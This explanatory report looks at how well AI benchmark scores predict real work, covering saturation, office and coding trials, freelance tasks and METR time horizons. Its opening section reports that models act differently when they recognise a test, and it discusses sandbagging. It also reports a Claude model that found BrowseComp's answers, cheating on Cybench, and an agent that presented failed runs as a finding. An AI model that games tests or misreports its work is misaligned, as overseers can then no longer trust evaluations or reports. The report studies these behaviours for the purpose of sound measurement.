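A low cheating rate could be misleading if models behave better when they recognize a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, a model would rate the test transcript as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the researchers asked directly, the results show how well models can recognize a test, but not how often they consider whether they are in one when nobody asks.

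System cards, the documents developers publish about new models, often report how frequently a model mentions, unprompted, that it is being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which this rate rose from 20% to 80% during training. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

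Because a model can also recognize a test without saying so, researchers look for signs of awareness inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found internal signals that separated test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models it studied. Several studies, including one in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, altered such signals and found that the models' safety-related behaviour changed.

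This is good evidence that awareness can affect conduct, but there is much less evidence that it affects capability scores. A model that recognizes a capability test could deliberately do badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*, or use its knowledge of the test to find the answers. The Claude model that recognized BrowseComp used its knowledge to obtain the answers, but that case doesn't show how much awareness changes scores in general. Testers could measure this by presenting the same tasks once as an obvious benchmark and once as ordinary work.

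It would also be hard to correct a capability score using a single measure of evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that different tests of awareness measure different things.

### When the best models all score near the top

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it said the model had saturated FrontierMath Tier 4, ARC-AGI-3 and ExploitBench. ARC-AGI-3 was only about six months old, whereas SWE-bench Verified had taken about 22 months to reach 95%. However, Astra scored much lower on ARC-AGI-3 in the organisers' Standard harness, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

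Saturation hides differences between models. In OpenAI's launch table, all five models with scores on the older ARC-AGI-1 are between 97.5% and 98.5%. ExploitBench has the same problem. Astra's score is only about 1.3 times Sol's on the original version, but more than three times Sol's on the recent vulnerabilities, even using Sol's better result of 11.5%.

When the leading models score near the maximum, a few faulty tasks can also decide their ranking. Suppose four of a benchmark's 200 tasks have wrong answers in the key. One model solves all 196 sound tasks and fails the faulty ones, so it scores 98.0%. Another solves only 194 of the sound tasks but has memorized the key's wrong answers to three of the faulty ones, so it scores 98.5% and ranks first. This is a realistic worry for GPQA Diamond, where only a few questions separate the leading models.

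A benchmark that includes impossible tasks can saturate well below 100%, and readers may mistake that ceiling for a limit of the models.

Undetected cheating can make a benchmark look saturated too early. Kouremetis and colleagues point out that Anthropic called Cybench saturated because Claude Opus 4.6 had pass rates near 100%, without auditing transcripts. When they ran the same model on 23 Cybench puzzles, it solved between 12 and 17 without cheating. But they gave it only one attempt of up to 30 minutes at each puzzle under each instruction, so cheating may not explain the whole difference.

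Developers usually replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one. In the first results from *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a set of 20 very long programming tasks, no combination of model and agent software passed more than 30% of its trials. The benchmark's developers also audited all 1,300 trials for cheating.

Replacing a benchmark makes progress harder to follow. Someone who saw Sol's 78.5% on ExploitBench and then Astra's 39.0% on the newer version might conclude that OpenAI's models had got worse. Testers can compare the two versions by running the same models on both, but this doesn't give a fixed conversion between scores. From the old ExploitBench to the new one, Astra's score fell by 61 points and Sol's by 67, or by 73 with the stricter turn limit.

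## Do the scores predict useful work outside the test?

Even a score free of leaks, cheating and luck can be a poor guide to how an agent will do at a job that doesn't resemble the test. Researchers have therefore begun to compare benchmark scores with how well agents do work that people already do, such as office tasks, changes to software projects and paid freelance jobs. Agents have mostly done worse at this work than their benchmark scores suggest, but they are improving quickly.

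### What automatic grading leaves out

Testers want to rerun a benchmark on every new model, so they choose tasks that a program or a language model can grade quickly. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Anson Ho compares this to searching only where a streetlight shines. Tasks that are easy to grade have clear instructions and a definite result, and much real work has neither. Ho's main example is GDPval. Models matched human experts on it within months, but AI's effect on the economy stayed small. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because companies take time to adopt even a very good tool.

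Ho's own attempt to hand over work to Claude Opus 4.5 is more informative. He gave it the results of a forecasting survey and asked for an article. The first draft had no graphs and left out some of the survey's questions. A program could have detected both faults. The draft also included explanations for the forecasters' mistakes without evidence, a fault that is much harder to detect automatically. After two rounds of feedback and about 40 comments, Ho still preferred to start from scratch.

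Turning real work into a test can also remove part of the work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that people wrote GitHub issues and pull requests for each other, often during long discussions. A coding benchmark keeps the issue and the tests but drops the discussion, where the programmers may have decided what to build.

Tasks that are easy to grade are also easy to train on, so benchmarks tend to cover the kinds of work in which models improve fastest. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven progress in mathematics and coding because a program can check the results. This method is harder to use for work like choosing a research direction, where success may take years to confirm.

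### An office that tests AI on its own work

Epoch AI has since turned Ho's experiment into a regular test. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October 2026 round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

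In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI graded AI models' work against the standard it expects of its staff. A score of 100% would mean it could safely hand over the task. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and the shortfall can undermine the rest of the work. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A grader that checked only whether the experiment had run and produced a report would have missed the problem.

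The next round, in November, included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the staff standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, but Astra averaged 65% on the office's tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

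In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a serious weakness in an agent that has to check its own work, because it may leave a poor draft unrevised.

The 17-point gap is good evidence that two models with equal benchmark scores can perform differently at work, but its size is uncertain. Suppose the November round also had 11 tasks, and the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks. The standard error would be about 7.5 points (25 / √11), and the true gap could be from about 2 to 32 points. The tasks also all come from one research organisation, and a law firm or a factory might rank the models differently.

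The finding that no model met the standard on any task also depends on which tasks remain in the test. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models can do, models will keep failing the remaining tasks even as AI does more of its staff's work.

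### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares how SWE-bench Verified's automated grader and project maintainers judged the same code. Four maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by agents. Their projects were the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

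Maintainers don't always agree with each other or with their own past decisions. To allow for this, the researchers mixed in human-written changes known to be good, as LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* explains. If maintainers accepted 80% of these human changes and 40% of an agent's changes, the agent's adjusted rate would be 40% divided by 80%, or 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, a summary of the study, reports that the merge rate averaged 24 percentage points below the automated score. Some changes were badly written, but others broke unrelated code or failed to do the main thing the task required.

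The study may make agents look less useful than they are. The agents had a single attempt, while a human programmer whose change is rejected usually gets comments and tries again. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on agents' abilities. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the figure of one half may not apply to current models. Newer tests such as FrontierCode build the maintainer's judgement into the score.

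### Private code

Testing on companies' private code is another check on the public benchmarks, because models can't have seen the solutions online. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a test built on codebases licensed from companies, including an event-planning app with more than 200,000 users. The instructions are brief, and the agent has to work out the company's rules from the code and surrounding tools.

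In one task, an agent has to fix a billing service that issues invoices without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some use an outside tax service that prices each sale by destination, and some collect no tax. Some customers are exempt whichever method the business uses. The agent also has to send each request to the right version of the tax service, because sending test invoices to the live version would cause a new problem even if the tax were calculated correctly. It has to report any address the service rejects but still let the invoice go through, and file the sale once the customer has paid.

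Claude Fable 5.1 came first on Real-SWE in September 2026, completing 38.8% of trials in Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra was second at 33.8% in Codex, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was third at 31.2% in Gemini CLI. GPT-5.6 Sol, also in Codex, came last of eight at 16.2%. These four models scored between 67.4% and 74.1% on DeepSWE, the public test of original tasks in existing projects. The private tasks in Real-SWE may be harder, so the lower scores don't by themselves show that the public test exaggerates ability.

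Real-SWE has only ten tasks, and each model attempted each one eight times. If the tasks vary in difficulty as much as those in the invented 70-task example in the section on trials, each score has a standard error of about 13 points. Fable 5.1's 5-point lead over Astra is therefore very weak evidence that Fable 5.1 would do better on another company's code.

The coding company Cursor built CursorBench because public tests didn't match the way people use its product. Public benchmarks often describe a bug in detail, while a Cursor user may type one vague sentence. Cursor takes its tasks from its own engineers' sessions, so they include vague requests like these. Private tests of this kind are closer to real use, but outsiders can't check them for faults.

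### Work that a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the index has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth an average of $600 each. Clark (2026) describes one project in *Import AI 464* in which the agent has to re-create a client's engagement ring with an emerald-cut centre.

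No program could decide whether a client would be happy with the ring, so human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional produced for the same project. The main score, the *automation rate*, is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent's rate was 2.5% at launch in October 2025. By July 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. Clark gives 16.1% for Fable 5, but the difference is less than one project. In November, Anthropic's launch table listed 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Out of 240 projects, the best result rose from about 6 to 38 to 99 in just over a year.

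Some of the improvement up to July came from the stronger agent software that the testers gave the newer models. The test also starts from a finished brief. A freelancer may spend much of a project finding out what the client wants, and comparing the final files doesn't measure that.

At a rate of 41.3%, clients would still have to inspect all of the agent's work, because they wouldn't know in advance which projects it would do well. Some of the work in the other 58.7% could still be useful. A floor plan with one misplaced door fails the comparison, but an architect might fix it in a few minutes.

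### Measuring ability in hours

METR, which ran the merge study, also measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled people's working time, that it completes half the time. METR calculates it roughly as follows:

1. Skilled people attempt a large set of tasks, and METR records how long each one takes them. For some very long tasks, it has to estimate the time.
2. The model attempts the same tasks, and METR records its successes and failures.
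3. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success for each length of task.
4. It finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

If *t* is the time a task takes a person and *h* is the model's time horizon, the curve has the form

1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*),

where *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the result is 50% whatever the value of *b*.

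*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months. Growth from one hour to 27 in 20 months implies an average doubling time of 4.2 months, so progress seems to have sped up slightly, although the tasks have also changed.

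A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 27 hours. The model may finish them much sooner, and it isn't necessarily reliable on them. The table shows the chances of success for a model with this horizon if *b* is 1, a value chosen for illustration.

| Time the task takes a person | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 99% |
| 3 hours | 90% |
| 6 hours 45 minutes | 80% |
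| 13 hours 30 minutes | 67% |
| 27 hours | 50% |
| 54 hours | 33% |

Someone who could accept only one failure in 100 would have to limit this model to tasks of about 15 minutes. The curve is also an average over many tasks. The results on repeated trials suggest that a model may pass some 27-hour tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

The horizon also depends on whose time METR measures. In its 2025 paper on long software tasks, METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to resolve issues in a project's code as the project's own maintainers did. A job that takes a newcomer 27 hours might take an experienced employee 1.5 to 5.4 hours. An employer with experienced staff would save less time by handing such a job to an agent than the headline figure implies.

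Different kinds of work have different horizons. In February 2026, Epoch AI noted that horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures. At 100 times shorter, a five-hour horizon becomes three minutes. The best models have since become very good at short office tasks on screen, so this ratio is probably out of date.

METR's November update also included tasks that require more judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were getting better at work that is hard to score, but nobody can express that progress in hours as confidently as progress on work that is easy to score.

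### Developers with and without AI

A controlled trial can measure usefulness more directly than a benchmark, because it compares how long people take with and without AI. METR ran one in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

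Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. We can infer little from the slowdown about today's agents, which are far more capable. The programmers' mistake is still relevant because many claims about AI's usefulness come from surveys that ask people how much time they save.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 and published early results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New participants took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so the figures alone don't establish that AI saved time.

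METR thought the true saving was probably larger. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and others held back tasks they especially wanted to use it for. The trial therefore missed many of the cases in which AI would have helped most. This problem gets worse as AI improves, because a fair comparison requires people willing to do half of their work without it.

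In November 2026, METR estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration.

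This evidence comes from real work but not from a controlled trial. Anthropic might also have sped up because it had more researchers or computing power, and METR had to judge how much each factor mattered. Part of the evidence is Anthropic's progress on Epoch AI's benchmark index. The index measures the new models, not the ones that helped build them, so the reasoning isn't entirely circular. But if benchmarks overstate how much better the new models are, the estimate of how much the older ones helped will also be too high.

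### Do benchmarks overstate or understate usefulness?

Those who think benchmarks overstate usefulness point to how open-ended real work is. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations. Epoch AI's office test supports their claim of a gap between the two kinds of task, since models did better at coding and data analysis than at designing experiments and interpreting the results.

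Benchmark scores may also understate how useful agents are, because the tests impose conditions that few users would choose. Someone using an agent can give it the jobs it does well, explain what the instructions leave out and send back a poor draft. The agents in the merge study might have fixed many rejected changes after one comment from a maintainer. An average over all tasks also includes jobs that a sensible user would never give to an agent.

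Whether an agent saves time depends partly on how long its work takes to check, which success rates don't measure. Suppose a task takes a person five hours, and an agent does it correctly 40% of the time. The person spends an hour writing the instructions and checking the result, and redoes the whole task if the agent fails. The average time is 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4 hours, so the agent saves an hour even though it fails more often than it succeeds. Now suppose another agent succeeds 80% of the time, but its work is so hard to check that instructions and review take four and a half hours. The average time is 4.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 5.5 hours, which is half an hour longer than the person would take alone.

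This helps explain why agents have spread quickly in programming, where running tests can reveal many mistakes with little effort. It also suggests that an agent with a modest score on the Remote Labor Index could be very useful to a client who can tell at a glance whether a ring looks right. A company that needs a legal opinion may get much less from an agent with a higher score, because a lawyer has to read every source to check the opinion.

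People who think benchmarks understate usefulness can also point out that measured gaps soon close. In Ho's February 2026 test at Epoch AI, one task was to move an article from Google Docs to a newsletter site, and the agent ChatGPT Atlas made up the footnotes. By December, the best models scored 98% on Artificial Analysis's test of office work in a browser. The tasks differ, but both involve editing documents through a screen. The rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index is even more striking, because people judge the agents' work against a professional's.

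However, a new model doesn't always close the gap. GPT-6 Astra averaged 65% in Epoch AI's October round, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged the same in November, while the leading Claude model rose from 65% to 82%. This comparison assumes that the tasks and grading stayed the same.
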